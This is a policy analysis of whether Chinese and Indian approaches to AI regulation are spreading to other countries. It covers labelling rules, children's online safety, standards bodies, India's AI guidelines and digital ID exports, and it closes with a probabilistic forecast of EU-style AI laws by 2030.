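*中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (Caixin, 2026) reports that Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's economic planning agency, said on November 3, 2026, that the government would speed up work on a "foundational, comprehensive" AI law and on safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems.

The announcement wasn't much of a turning point. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed an AI bill in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then left it out in 2025. In its 2026 plan, it again promises to accelerate comprehensive AI legislation, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda*. But in March the head of the legislature's standing committee promised only more research, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026). Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities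 for 2026* (2026), the official summary of both bodies' priorities, mentions road traffic, teachers and childcare but not AI. The planning agency had made much the same promise in July.

A general law could make China's approach easier to copy. Schwartz argued that EU privacy law spread partly because a single statute is convenient to copy, and China doesn't yet have one for AI. A foreign drafter has to choose among separate measures that depend on Chinese laws about cybersecurity, data and personal information. Li and Chen (2023), in *From Brussels Effect to Gravity Assists*, describe the personal information law as inspired by the GDPR, and compare China's use of the European model to a spacecraft that uses a planet's gravity to gain speed on its own course. A country that copies this law may therefore be copying parts of the GDPR indirectly.

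### What the labelling dates show

Labelling is the Chinese rule with the most foreign counterparts:

| Law or rule | Final version | Labelling duty applies from |
|---|---|---|
| China's rules on "deep synthesis" (deepfakes and similar content) | November 2022 | January 2023 |
| EU AI Act | May 2024 | August 2026, later for some existing systems |
| California's AI Transparency Act | September 2024 | August 2026, after a postponement |
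| South Korea's AI Basic Act | December 2024 | January 2026 |
| China's labelling measures | March 2025 | September 2025 |
| Kazakhstan's AI law | November 2025 | January 2026 |
| Vietnam's AI law | December 2025 | March 2026 |
| India's amended platform rules | February 2026 | February 2026 |

China comes first in both columns, but the EU drafted its rule earlier than the table suggests. The European Commission proposed a duty to disclose deepfakes in April 2021, nine months before China published its draft on deep synthesis. However, China had required labels on deepfake audio and video since January 2020, under rules for online media, so which of them came first depends on which Chinese rules are counted.

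The EU can't have taken its labelling duty from China's 2025 measures, because the EU's text was final before China published even a draft of them. Even when a Chinese rule came first, the timing alone can't show whether another country copied it or both rules had a common cause. Convincing image generators reached the public in 2022, and governments everywhere began to worry about fake pictures at about the same time. They also had a common technical source, a standard for recording a file's origin in its metadata that an industry coalition called C2PA published in 2022.

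A law that resembles an earlier one isn't necessarily a copy. China published its draft labelling measures on September 14, 2024, and California's governor signed a law covering both visible and hidden labels five days later. The Californian bill had been before the legislature since January, so it can't have come from the Chinese draft, though it would have looked like a copy if it had taken another year to pass.

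Distinctive details shared with China's rules would be better evidence of copying. China's hidden label must name the provider and give the content a reference number, which helps the authorities trace it. Zhang Linghan, a Chinese law professor, says tracing is one of the measures' purposes, according to Geopolitechs' *China‘s new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*. None of the foreign laws in the table has China's three grades of platform label. Kazakhstan requires a machine-readable mark and a visible warning, which fits the EU's wording about as well as China's.

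### Did the EU take its rules for children from China?

The boldest claim about Chinese influence is about the KIDS Act, which the European Commission proposed in September 2026. The act would restrict under-15s' access to various online services and add requirements for parental controls and user safety (Marsh, 2026, *The EU KIDS Act Shows What's Wrong with Europe's Tech Policymaking*). *Bye-bye Brussels Effect. Hello, Beijing Effect!*, a response from the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, argues that the proposal combines age-based bans with rules on product design, and borrows more from Australia and China than from the EU's own tradition.

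| Date | Rule |
|---|---|
| 2007 | China makes online games cut rewards for minors who play too long |
| 2011 | South Korea bans under-16s from online games between midnight and 6 a.m., a rule it later repeals |
| 2019 | China sets daily limits and a night curfew for minors' gaming |
| August 2021 | China cuts minors' gaming to one hour on Fridays, weekends and holidays |
| August 2023 | China proposes limits on minors' smartphone use |
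| October 2025 | California requires companion chatbots to remind minors to take breaks |
| December 2025 | Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s takes effect |
| July 2026 | China's rules on AI companions take effect |
| August 2026 | France's Constitutional Council strikes down a ban for under-15s |
| September 2026 | The European Commission proposes the KIDS Act |

The case for Australian influence is good. The ODI says that European countries studied Australia's social media ban and tried to imitate it. Australia and the EU also work together on age checks, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Is There a ‘Canberra Effect’ From the Social Media Ban?* The Commission's proposal looks more like emulation than learning, because it came only nine months after the ban took effect, when early research was already casting doubt on the results.

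The evidence for China is weaker. The ODI calls China's gaming restrictions a striking precedent, but that shows only that China acted first. A clause that allowed children a set number of hours would be a fairly clear sign of Chinese influence, while bans by age and rules against addictive design have several other possible sources. The EU's Digital Services Act already required platforms to protect minors, and the Commission published more than 60 pages of guidelines on that duty in 2025 (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*). American juries had also found in March 2026 that Meta and YouTube negligently designed addictive services. Steininger (2026, *EU Kids Act*) expects the proposal to have limited consequences even for games, where China's rules are best known, because it uses Europe's existing age-rating system as a benchmark.

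These rules may not have a single origin. AEI, an American think tank, notes that many US states restricted minors' access before Australia did, and that none of their laws seem to draw on the Australian one. Australia also had domestic reasons for its ban. Tech Policy Press links it to a campaign by News Corp's Australian newspapers, which began after Meta declined to renew its payments to news publishers.

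The dates suggest that China could have borrowed its rules on AI companions from elsewhere. California's governor signed the state's law requiring break reminders, at least every three hours for known minors, two months before China published its draft. Duball, in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*, calls China the "latest" jurisdiction to act. A break reminder in a future Malaysian law would be weak evidence of Chinese influence, while a ban on virtual relatives for minors would be much stronger evidence. The closest foreign match to China's time limits is probably Vietnam's rule, which has limited under-18s to an hour per game and three hours a day since December 2024, though it covers games rather than AI.

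### Chinese equipment, models and training courses

Chinese companies have sold surveillance cameras, data centres and telecoms networks to many governments, and some of the buyers have then copied European law. Huawei helped build a police surveillance network in Nairobi in the 2010s, and Kenya passed a privacy law much like the GDPR in 2019. Serbia bought Huawei cameras for Belgrade but also has a GDPR-style law. As a candidate for EU membership, it will have to adopt the AI Act.

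Surveillance equipment could also lead to changes in the law later, because a state that has paid for a system has a reason to legalise its use, whoever made it. In 2021 and 2022 Serbia's government proposed legalising biometric surveillance in public places, which would have let the police make fuller use of such cameras. It withdrew the proposal both times after protests.

Open-weight models can spread the effects of Chinese rules to other countries without any change in those countries' laws. Chinese developers train their models to pass the CAC's tests, and some of the resulting refusals remain when someone abroad downloads the model. Users can remove these refusals with further training, as the American company Perplexity did in February 2025 when it released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that would discuss subjects censored in China. The best-documented legal responses to Chinese models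 have been restrictions. Italy's privacy regulator blocked DeepSeek's app in January 2025, and Australia and Taiwan banned it from government devices.

Chinese training courses for foreign officials appear to have the strongest link to legislation, though not to AI laws. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors civil liberties, reported in 2018 that officials from 36 of the 65 countries it studied had attended Chinese courses or seminars on new media or information management. Vietnamese officials attended one in 2017, and a year later Vietnam passed a cybersecurity law that resembled China's and required some companies to store data in the country. The similar text is better evidence of Chinese influence than the timing alone, but Vietnam's one-party government had its own reasons to want such a law and may have sent officials to China because it was already planning one.

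### Standards and the Shanghai organisation

China has led the development of 78 international AI standards, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). Of these, 29 cover general subjects such as data governance and security, and 49 cover particular uses such as smart cities and manufacturing. China has also worked with several other countries on a proposed international guideline about the risks of generative AI, including deepfakes and model poisoning.

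The figure comes from China's market regulator through the state news agency. China can also lead a standard's development without any government requiring its use. A standard for smart water management may help sell Chinese equipment without affecting any country's AI law. The generative AI guideline could matter more if other countries refer to it in their own rules. Human Rights in China (2026), an advocacy group, warns that China increasingly builds political requirements into its domestic technical standards. China would need the support of other countries' standards bodies to put those requirements into an international standard, and the most political parts would probably be removed in the process.

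China has also founded an international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. On July 16, 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to create it. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia among the founding members. The agreement's stated aims are to promote cooperation and global governance, and to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Xinhua's account mentions no power to make binding rules, inspect companies or punish members. Each member will presumably have to decide whether to write any WAICO recommendations into law.

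WAICO membership is weak evidence of which rules a country prefers. Kazakhstan's president praised China's leadership at the launch, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). But Kazakhstan's AI law has several EU features, and the country is also in Pax Silica. Indonesia also has a trade agreement with the United States. Such governments seem to join whatever offers them investment, technology or a say in decisions. WAICO is also less than five months old, so it is unlikely to have changed any member's law yet.

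### Two views of the "Beijing Effect"

The legal scholars Matthew Erie and Thomas Streinz popularised the phrase "Beijing Effect" in a 2021 article about data governance. They argued that China's influence works differently from the EU's. Governments in developing countries want affordable digital infrastructure, and many also want control over data within their borders. China supplies the infrastructure and an example of that control. A government can adopt Chinese technical standards and ways of managing data without copying a Chinese law, so in their view a count of copied statutes misses most of the influence.

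The opposing view is that a country can import a Chinese system without adopting Chinese law. Kenya and Serbia are evidence for this view, as is the small share of countries that had the control model of data transfers in 2019, about one in ten. China's AI rules also depend on conditions that are hard to reproduce. Chinese officials can block foreign services that don't comply, they deal with many large domestic developers, and companies in China already expect to need permission to operate online.

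These views conflict less than they seem to. Erie and Streinz rejected the idea that China simply exports its political system along with its equipment. Their argument explains why Vietnam might want to keep data at home, and the opposing argument explains why no country has clearly copied China's filing and testing rules for generative AI. On AI legislation, the opposing argument is better supported so far, because there is no well-documented case of a country changing its AI law in response to Chinese equipment, models, training, standards or diplomacy. However, researchers have studied this much less than the spread of EU law.

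But some of the necessary powers are becoming more common. Malaysia has required large social media and messaging services to hold a licence since January 2025. A year later it blocked the chatbot Grok over sexual deepfakes, then restored access within two weeks, after the company added safeguards. So a medium-sized country can make a foreign developer change a product once the harm is visible. Testing every public chatbot before launch would be much harder, since Malaysia would need examiners for hundreds of products and a way to stop developers from launching there last.

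## Whether other countries are following India's approach to AI

India has so far left AI to its existing laws and regulators. A government that can't pay examiners to test hundreds of chatbots could do the same. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), drafted by a committee for the IT ministry, say this approach could benefit countries in the Global South. Those countries have shown much more interest in India's digital identity software than in its AI policy.

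### What the guidelines contain

The committee recommended regulating the uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. For example, the central bank would oversee an AI lending tool because it already supervises lenders. The seven principles came from a central bank committee, which wrote them for finance in August 2025, and the drafters adapted them for other sectors. One principle, "Innovation over Restraint", gives responsible innovation priority over caution when other things are equal.

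The binding rules come from existing law. Someone who impersonates another person with a deepfake can break the Information Technology Act and the criminal code, and a company that trains a model on personal data without consent is accountable under the data protection act. Consumer law also applies. The committee wanted a review of the law against prenatal sex selection, because an AI model that reads scans could reveal the sex of a foetus. It also found that the Information Technology Act, which is more than 20 years old, doesn't make clear who is liable for what an AI system generates.

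For other risks, the committee preferred voluntary measures, such as publishing test results, encouraged by rewards like government endorsement. It acknowledged that nobody can enforce them in court, and expected some to become compulsory later.

The most distinctive idea in the guidelines is "techno-legal" regulation, which means building legal requirements into software. The committee's main example is DEPA, a data-sharing system that India first used in finance. When a lender asks to see a customer's bank records, the customer approves specific records, and the system issues a digital token that releases only those. The committee thought a version of DEPA could make the use of personal data in AI training easier to audit. But it warned that privacy tools can make a model perform worse, and that DEPA can do little about harm a model causes after training.

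Automatic enforcement would suit a country with few inspectors, but it works only for rules that a computer can check, such as a requirement that a customer agree before a bank statement is shared. Software can't easily decide whether a hiring tool treated an applicant fairly.

### The rule on synthetic media

India's one binding rule made specifically for AI is the February 2026 amendment for online platforms. Bar and Bench's *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI-generated content, takedown timelines reduced* (2026) explains that the IT ministry issued it on February 10 under its existing powers in the Information Technology Act. Parliament therefore didn't have to pass a new law. The amendment took effect ten days later, which the law firm Cyril Amarchand Mangaldas calls "an aggressive timeline" in its *Summary Note* (2026).

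The rule covers sound, images and video created or altered artificially so that they appear real. It doesn't cover text, which Chinese chatbots have to label, and it exempts routine editing, accessibility improvements and good-faith educational or design work. Synthetic material must carry a label and information about its origin, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026). The deadline for removing flagged unlawful content fell from 36 hours to three. The government has since proposed that labels on video stay visible throughout, The Pioneer reports.

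This rule is the easiest part of India's approach to copy. A ministry with similar powers over platforms could issue much the same text within weeks, and if its version included a three-hour deadline, that would be good evidence that it had borrowed from India. No clear foreign copy has appeared yet. The deadline may work less well elsewhere, because large platforms have hundreds of millions of users in India, which gives them a strong reason to pay for moderators who can meet it.

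### India's changing position on an AI law

As late as December 19, 2025, the government told the upper house of parliament that India didn't need a single AI law for all sectors at that stage. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, reversed that position in October 2026. EconoTimes notes that he didn't say why.

The committee had left room for this reversal. It had rejected a separate law only on its "current assessment of risks", and its long-term plan included drafting new laws as risks emerged. An Indian AI law might keep much of the present approach. Vaishnaw wants the delayed consultation paper to lay the foundation for a "techno-legal" framework, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026). He also said that legislation alone can't govern AI and that industry must take the main responsibility for its risks, according to IANS's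 *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026).

The government no longer rules out an AI statute, but it hasn't published a bill that foreign drafters could study.

### Countries that chose light regulation first

Britain, Singapore and Japan cannot have been following India's AI guidelines, which India published in November 2025, after all three had acted. Britain's government published a white paper in March 2023 that gave existing regulators five principles to apply to AI and proposed no new statute. Singapore issued a voluntary framework in 2019 and in 2022 added AI Verify, a toolkit companies can use to test their own systems. Japan's law promoting AI also came before India's guidelines.

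Any influence probably ran from other countries to India. The Indian committee was instructed to study developments abroad, and its section on copyright mentions Britain, Singapore, Japan and the EU as places that let developers mine text and data in some circumstances.

The British example also makes India's influence harder to detect. Two of India's marker provisions, relying on existing law and giving national principles to sector regulators, are also in the British white paper. If Ghana adopted the same arrangement next year, only its officials' explanations could show whether they had India or Britain in mind. There is no well-known case of a government naming India's guidelines as its model, but the guidelines are only 13 months old, and a minister's passing reference to them could easily go unnoticed abroad.

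### What governments agreed to in New Delhi

India had a good opportunity to promote its approach when it hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the latest in a series that began in Britain in 2023. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that 86 countries and two international organisations signed the final declaration. *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), on the Indian information portal Vikaspedia, gives a later count of 91 countries and organisations, probably because a few signed late.

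The signatories of the New Delhi declaration included the United States and China. The United States had refused to sign the declaration of the previous summit, in Paris, so its support was a diplomatic success for India. But the text contains no concrete commitments. It sets out voluntary principles under seven headings, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026), and mentions optional projects such as pooling research capabilities. It also stresses respect for national sovereignty. Governments that signed it can still copy the EU AI Act or China's filing rules, or choose not to copy any country's rules.

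The summit had more definite results for investment. Vaishnaw said India had secured more than $250 billion in infrastructure commitments, according to NewsX's *What Is Delhi AI Declaration* (2026). That investment may make India a more important market for AI companies, but it doesn't commit any other government to India's rules.

### Digital identity and payment systems

India has had much more success exporting what it calls digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems such as Aadhaar (its biometric identity programme) and UPI (its instant payment system). In the foreword to the guidelines, the IT ministry's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, calls these systems "a globally replicable model". If adopting India's technology led countries to copy its laws, the effect should be visible in the countries that have adopted these systems.

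| Measure | Number |
|---|---|
| Countries with government agreements on India's digital public infrastructure | 23 |
| Countries with agreements to use or try MOSIP, an identity platform inspired by Aadhaar | 29 |
| Countries known to use MOSIP in national systems | At least 5 |
| People registered in MOSIP systems by the end of 2025 | More than 161 million |

India's National e-Governance Division gives the first figure in *India has signed MoU / agreements with 23 countries*, which describes the aim as mainly "replication and adoption" of Indian platforms. Biometric Update gives the second in *MOSIP Connect 2026 targets sustainability, practical use cases for digital ID* (2026). The two figures can't be added because some countries may have signed both kinds of agreement.

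The five users are the Philippines, Ethiopia, Uganda, Sierra Leone and Morocco, although Morocco uses MOSIP for civil registration and social benefits rather than as its main identity system. Nigeria is moving the records of over 124 million people to a MOSIP-based system. According to MOSIP, more than 90% of residents of the Philippines have registered. That is roughly 100 million people, so the Philippines probably accounts for most of the 161 million.

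MOSIP is not quite an export of the Indian state. Biometric Update's *Understanding MOSIP* (2026) explains that Aadhaar's design was too specific to India for other countries to reuse. A university in Bangalore therefore developed a more adaptable open-source platform, with money from the Gates Foundation and other donors. A country normally adopts it in stages:

1. The government signs a memorandum for a free pilot, which doesn't oblige it to continue.
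2. Over three or four months, its engineers learn the system and register perhaps 2,000 or 3,000 people. They normally delete the data afterwards.
3. If the government decides to go ahead, it finds the money and hires companies to build the full system. Ethiopia's identity programme has $350 million from the World Bank.

Most countries that finished a pilot have continued towards a full system. They are learning from results rather than emulating other countries, but an AI law is much harder to test on 3,000 people.

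India gains little leverage from MOSIP, because a country that uses it already has the code and can change suppliers. In some places abroad, such as France, UPI only lets Indian visitors pay in shops. Peru and Namibia went further in 2024, when their central banks agreed to work with the international arm of UPI's operator on similar systems of their own.

Countries that adopt Indian software don't seem to have copied Indian law. Morocco passed its privacy law in 2009, the Philippines in 2012 and Uganda in 2019, all before India passed its own in 2023. Ethiopia's law came a year after India's but is closer to the GDPR. The pattern is similar for AI. Morocco was the first country to use MOSIP, yet the Inter-Parliamentary Union lists it among the countries whose AI legislation the EU Act has influenced. Peru wants an Indian-style payment system, but its AI law has European features. Kenya and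 Serbia similarly bought Chinese surveillance equipment but copied European privacy law.

MOSIP has some rules built into its design, including encryption, consent and limits on the data it shares. A system built this way might confirm that a customer is over 18 without revealing their date of birth. But a government can change the code, and citizens can't sue over a design principle that national law doesn't require.

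### What India took from the GDPR

India's data protection act shows how selectively a large country can borrow from foreign law. A 2019 bill was fairly close to the GDPR and included a right to data portability and fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. The government withdrew the bill in 2022 and the next year passed a shorter act that had neither feature.

| Subject | GDPR | India's 2023 act |
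|---|---|---|
| Scope | One law for all sectors | One law for all sectors, but only for digital data |
| Individual rights | Include access, correction, deletion, portability and objection | Include access, correction and deletion, but not portability or a general right to object |
| Legal grounds for using data | Six, including consent and a company's "legitimate interests" | Consent or one of a list of specified uses |
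| Sending data abroad | Requires a legal condition, such as an adequacy decision or standard contract | Allowed unless the government restricts the destination |
| Data that people have made public themselves | Covered | Not covered |
| Highest fine | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | ₹2.5 billion (roughly €25 million) |
| State agencies | Covered, with limited exceptions | The government can exempt its own agencies |

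India kept the GDPR's basic structure and several of its rights, but its rule on data transfers is closer to the American open model. It also added features such as registered "consent managers", through which people can give and withdraw consent. The exemption for data that people publish about themselves may help AI developers, because they train models on large amounts of text from the internet. But the AI committee thought it was unclear how far the act's exemptions cover such training. It also suggested that India might yet introduce data portability.

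The act is also a weak foundation for the AI guidelines at present, because most of its duties on companies were not due to begin until May 2027 under rules the government issued in November 2025. A government that copies India's reliance on existing law should therefore check whether its own laws are in force.

### How well the approach would suit poorer countries

India's approach appeals to lower-income countries mainly because it is cheap. A country that adopted it wouldn't need a new AI regulator or a network of product-testing bodies. It could publish principles, set up a small coordinating group and ask its existing regulators to handle AI in their own sectors. India also has more than 1.4 billion people, so companies have good reason to build whatever labelling tools it requires, and they could then offer those tools to other countries at little extra cost.

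But India already had the institutions that make this approach workable. PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a summary from the government's press office, lists separate regulators for banking, securities and insurance, a national cyber response agency and a subsidised pool of over 38,000 AI chips. Even so, the drafting committee mentioned India's limited regulatory capacity. In a country where the central bank has no AI specialists and there is no privacy law, the same policy would rely on companies to manage many risks voluntarily. Such a country would also struggle to enforce an EU-style law, so India's approach may still be the better choice if the government strengthens the regulators it relies on.

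The larger obstacle to India's influence is that its guidelines contain little to copy. Their principles, such as fairness and accountability, appear in dozens of other documents, and a government doesn't need India's example to put off passing a law. India's platform rule and data protection act give foreign drafters much more usable text. An Indian AI statute would give them even more, but India would no longer be an example of a large country that manages without one.

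## A forecast to 2030 and the signs that would change it

The next four years should settle several questions, including whether India passes an AI law. Some earlier forecasts about AI laws were precise enough to check, and their accuracy gives an idea of how much to trust a new one.

### How earlier forecasts have done

The most detailed forecast, Siegmann and Anderljung's *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), predicted that other governments would adopt parts of the EU AI Act, especially those that trade a lot with the EU. That year Brookings expected the Act to shape other countries' rules only moderately. Later forecasts also covered the United States. The State of AI Report, an annual industry review, predicted a presidential order against state AI laws.

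| Forecast | Prediction | What has happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022 | Other countries will adopt parts of the AI Act | South Korea, Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Peru have | Right |
| Same | The EU will have more influence than the United States or China | True of general AI laws so far | Right so far |
| Same | Countries with close trade ties to the EU are especially likely to copy it | Kazakhstan did, but Switzerland and Britain didn't | Mixed |
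| Same | China is more likely than the United States to adopt EU-like rules | Neither has a similar national law, and Colorado replaced its own | Unsettled |
| Brookings, 2022 | The Act will have a limited effect on other countries' laws | Most adopters took a few features | Right |
| Same | Most websites worldwide will tell users that a chatbot is AI | The EU duty began only in August 2026 | Too early |
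| Ben Crum, 2025 | AI rules will spread mainly through learning | Most adopters legislated before the EU had results | Wrong so far |
| CEPA, about 2025 | Few countries will copy the Act unless a scandal changes their minds | Vietnam and Kazakhstan have since borrowed from it | Partly right |
| State of AI Report | A presidential order against state AI laws | Trump signed one in December 2025 | Right |

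The mixed result on trade is a reason not to use trade figures to forecast what each country will do. Switzerland depends far more on the EU market than Peru does, yet Peru's AI law is closer to the EU's. Counting the laws that countries have passed seems a better place to start.

Forecasting platforms have a good record on AI laws, partly because some of their questions were easy by the time they closed. On Metaculus, which combines its users' predictions, PhilippSchoenegger (2021) asked when the EU would pass the AI Act. The last community forecast, made when the Act needed only a final formal vote, was May 30, 2024, nine days after the actual date. *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023) had a final forecast of 99%, and the answer was yes.

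### What the platforms expect now

Only one platform question with a forecast deals directly with the spread of AI laws. Metaculus' *How many of the following countries will enact a national-level law* covers laws enacted before 2030 that restrict the deployment of high-risk AI, and the estimate in June 2026 was 7.72 countries. That estimate covers only the countries on the question's list, not the whole world. The question's requirement is also easier to meet than four of the five EU marker provisions. A second question, Metaculus' *How many of the following countries will enact a comprehensive national-level AI* (2025), attracted no forecasters.

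The other questions are about the United States:

- Traders on Kalshi, a prediction market, gave a 32% chance in March 2026 that a law restricting products based on large language models would pass by the end of the year, according to Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* By early June the figure was 17%, as ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?* shows. Only about $7,100 had changed hands.
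- Polymarket, a larger market, had a federal AI safety bill at 13% on May 30, according to Miller (2026), in *Understanding the Low Odds of a Federal AI Safety Bill by 2027*.
- Users of Manifold, which runs on play money, gave a 24% chance in March that Congress would override state AI laws by January 3, 2027. Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* counts even a law that only penalises states for regulating AI.
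- In May, Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* stood at 26% for a new safety requirement on private developers or deployers during 2026.
- A longer question, listed on Metaculus' *If Trump is elected president in 2024, will AI foundation model reporting* (2025), asks whether the United States will make safety checks for AI models compulsory before January 20, 2029. The forecast was 25% in November 2025.

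These odds are out of date. The chance of a statute this year must now be much lower, because less than four weeks of 2026 remain and none of the main federal bills has become law. The 25% chance of compulsory checks by 2029 is probably too low, because it predates the three major bills now in Congress. A 50% chance of a federal statute with binding duties for frontier developers by the end of 2030 seems reasonable.

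### Questions that will have an answer in 2030

The following questions should have clear answers on December 31, 2030, whereas a forecast about which approach will "win" would be hard to check. Each question excludes the EU, the three other members of the European Economic Area, official candidates for EU membership, and the country where the approach it covers began.

1. **EU-style law.** How many countries have enacted a law with at least four of the five EU markers? Partial matches don't count. A law qualifies even if some of its duties start later.
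2. **Frontier duties.** How many have a binding rule that makes developers above a threshold of computing power or revenue publish a safety plan and report serious incidents?
3. **Chinese-style assessment.** How many require public generative AI services to pass a government test of their answers before launch?
4. **Guidelines without a statute.** How many have an official policy, still in effect, of using guidelines and existing law instead of a general AI act? A government that has simply not legislated doesn't count.

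Answering these questions will require more than one list of laws. The tracker that Simpson works on covered 29 jurisdictions in January 2026 but left out Kazakhstan, whose AI law came into force that month. Comparitech's *AI legislation* covers 178 countries but applies a looser definition. In early 2026 it found comprehensive AI legislation in 33 countries, including all 27 EU members and China, which has no single AI law.

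### How fast countries are passing AI laws

At least eight countries outside the EU have passed a general AI law:

| Year | Countries | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Peru | 1 |
| 2024 | South Korea | 1 |
| 2025 | El Salvador, Japan, Kazakhstan, Vietnam, Taiwan | 5 |
| 2026, to December 6 | Russia | 1 |

Russia's law is the newest on the list and the least like the EU's. Xinhua's *Russia passes AI law establishing legal framework for foundation models* (2026) reports that the law creates two categories of model, "sovereign" and "national", and that models in both must comply with Russian law and the country's "traditional moral and spiritual values". The government can require public bodies to use only these models. President Putin signed the law in July, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Путин подписал закон о поддержке развития ИИ* (2026). It deals mainly with large foundation models,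 so its place on the list is debatable.

Seven of the eight laws came in the about two and a half years since EU governments gave the AI Act their final approval in May 2024, a rate of 2.8 a year. Counting from January 2023, there were eight laws in nearly four years, or 2.0 a year. New privacy laws have come faster, averaging 3.3 a year since 1973 and 5.4 a year since 2020.

The Poisson distribution turns a rate like this into a range. It gives the chance of each possible number of events when they happen independently at a steady average rate. If λ is the expected number, the chance of exactly k events is:

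P(k) = λ<sup>k</sup> × e<sup>−λ</sup> / k!

About four years remain until the end of 2030, so a rate of 2.8 a year gives λ = 11.2. The chance of exactly 11 new laws is then about 12%. Adding up the chances for neighbouring numbers gives a range that has at least an 80% chance of containing the result:

| Assumed rate | Laws a year | Expected new laws by the end of 2030 | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
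| AI laws since January 2023 | 2.0 | 8 | 5–12 |
| AI laws since May 2024 | 2.8 | 11 | 7–16 |
| Privacy laws since 1973 | 3.3 | 13 | 9–18 |
| Privacy laws since 2020 | 5.4 | 22 | 16–28 |

The second row is the best starting point, but its range is too narrow because it is based on only seven laws. A true rate anywhere between about 1.6 and 4.7 laws a year could have produced that number by chance. Allowing for this widens the range to between 5 and 19 new laws.

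The laws have also come at an uneven pace. PPC Land's *Asia's AI laws are finally here and they couldn't be more different* counts four Asian laws within 13 months. Kazakhstan, Vietnam and Taiwan passed theirs in November and December 2025, and only Russia has followed. If governments copy one another, laws will come in clusters, which makes very low and very high totals more likely than the formula suggests.

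Comparitech found 47 countries working towards national AI legislation. Eleven new laws by 2030 would mean just under a quarter of those countries succeed. That seems plausible, since Brazil has already spent more than three years on its bill and Canada abandoned one.

### From any AI law to an EU-style law

None of the eight laws has four full EU markers, and none has more than two. This makes it hard to estimate the share of future laws that will reach four. A share of zero would rule out something that has merely not happened yet. A standard correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record:

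share = (0 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 10%

That estimate may be too high. A law with four of the five markers must include turnover-based fines or separate duties for general-purpose models, the two markers that governments have been most reluctant to copy. Comparitech also judges that no national law now in preparation is quite as wide-ranging as the AI Act.

Ten percent of 11.2 laws is 1.1. The next step is to adjust this number for four conditions that could make the next four years different from the last few. The sizes of these adjustments are judgements.

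| Condition | Adjustment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No reward like an adequacy decision | × 1.0 | All eight countries legislated without one, so their rate already reflects its absence |
| Postponed EU duties | × 0.9 | Legislators have shown little reaction, but they will have no results from the high-risk duties before 2028 |
| American pressure | × 0.7 | It is strongest against rules that fall mainly on American companies, such as large fines and duties for model developers |
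| Major AI accident | 30% chance of × 2 | Ministers would need to act quickly, and the EU has a complete text ready |

The expected number of countries is about 0.7 (11.2 × 10% × 0.9 × 0.7) without an accident and about 1.4 with one.

The adjustment for an accident applies to an event before the end of 2028 that causes at least 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage and that an official inquiry attributes mainly to an AI system. CEPA argues that a single headline-grabbing failure could give politicians a reason to adopt the EU's existing text. In a small example of alarm leading to demands for a general law, the British Parliament's human rights committee called for a comprehensive AI bill in September 2026 after a wave of public fear about extinction, according to The News International's *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (2026). But an accident involving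 a very capable model could also lead governments to copy California's frontier rules, which deal with catastrophic risks directly, so the adjustment only doubles the expected number.

Brazil needs a separate estimate because its bill already has all five markers. The bill has a 75% chance of becoming law by the end of 2030. The deputies have postponed their vote, but they have four more years to hold it. If the bill passes, there is perhaps a 60% chance that it keeps at least four markers, which is enough to qualify. Together, these estimates give a 45% chance that Brazil enacts a qualifying law by the end of 2030.

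Combining Brazil with the estimate for all other countries gives these probabilities:

| Countries with an EU-style law at the end of 2030 | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 23% |
| One | 38% |
| Two | 24% |
| Three or more | 15% |

There is therefore a 77% chance of at least one such country, most likely Brazil. A large group of near-copies, like the one that followed the GDPR, is very unlikely by 2030. Many more countries will probably have one or two of the markers.

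### How much each assumption matters

The table below changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Changed assumption | At least one country | Three or more |
|---|---|---|
| None (the forecast above) | 77% | 15% |
| Brazil passes a law with at least four markers | 100% | 23% |
| Brazil's bill fails or loses two markers | 58% | 8% |
| American pressure has no effect | 84% | 25% |
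| The EU postpones its high-risk duties again (× 0.6 in place of × 0.9) | 70% | 7% |
| The EU offers a trade reward for similar AI laws (× 1.5) | 85% | 27% |
| A major accident happens | 87% | 28% |
| No major accident happens | 73% | 9% |
| AI laws arrive at privacy's recent rate | 89% | 37% |
| Only 5% of new laws have four markers | 65% | 4% |

Whether at least one country closely copies the EU's law by 2030 depends mostly on Brazil. The chance that three or more do so depends mostly on how quickly countries pass AI laws and what share of those laws closely copy the EU's, the two estimates with the least evidence. Someone who thinks AI laws will soon spread as fast as privacy laws would put the chance of three or more at over a third. Someone who thinks Laplace's rule overestimates how often countries copy the EU would put it at about one in twenty.

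### Frontier duties, pre-launch tests and guidelines

The other three questions have too little history for the same calculation, so these estimates are looser.

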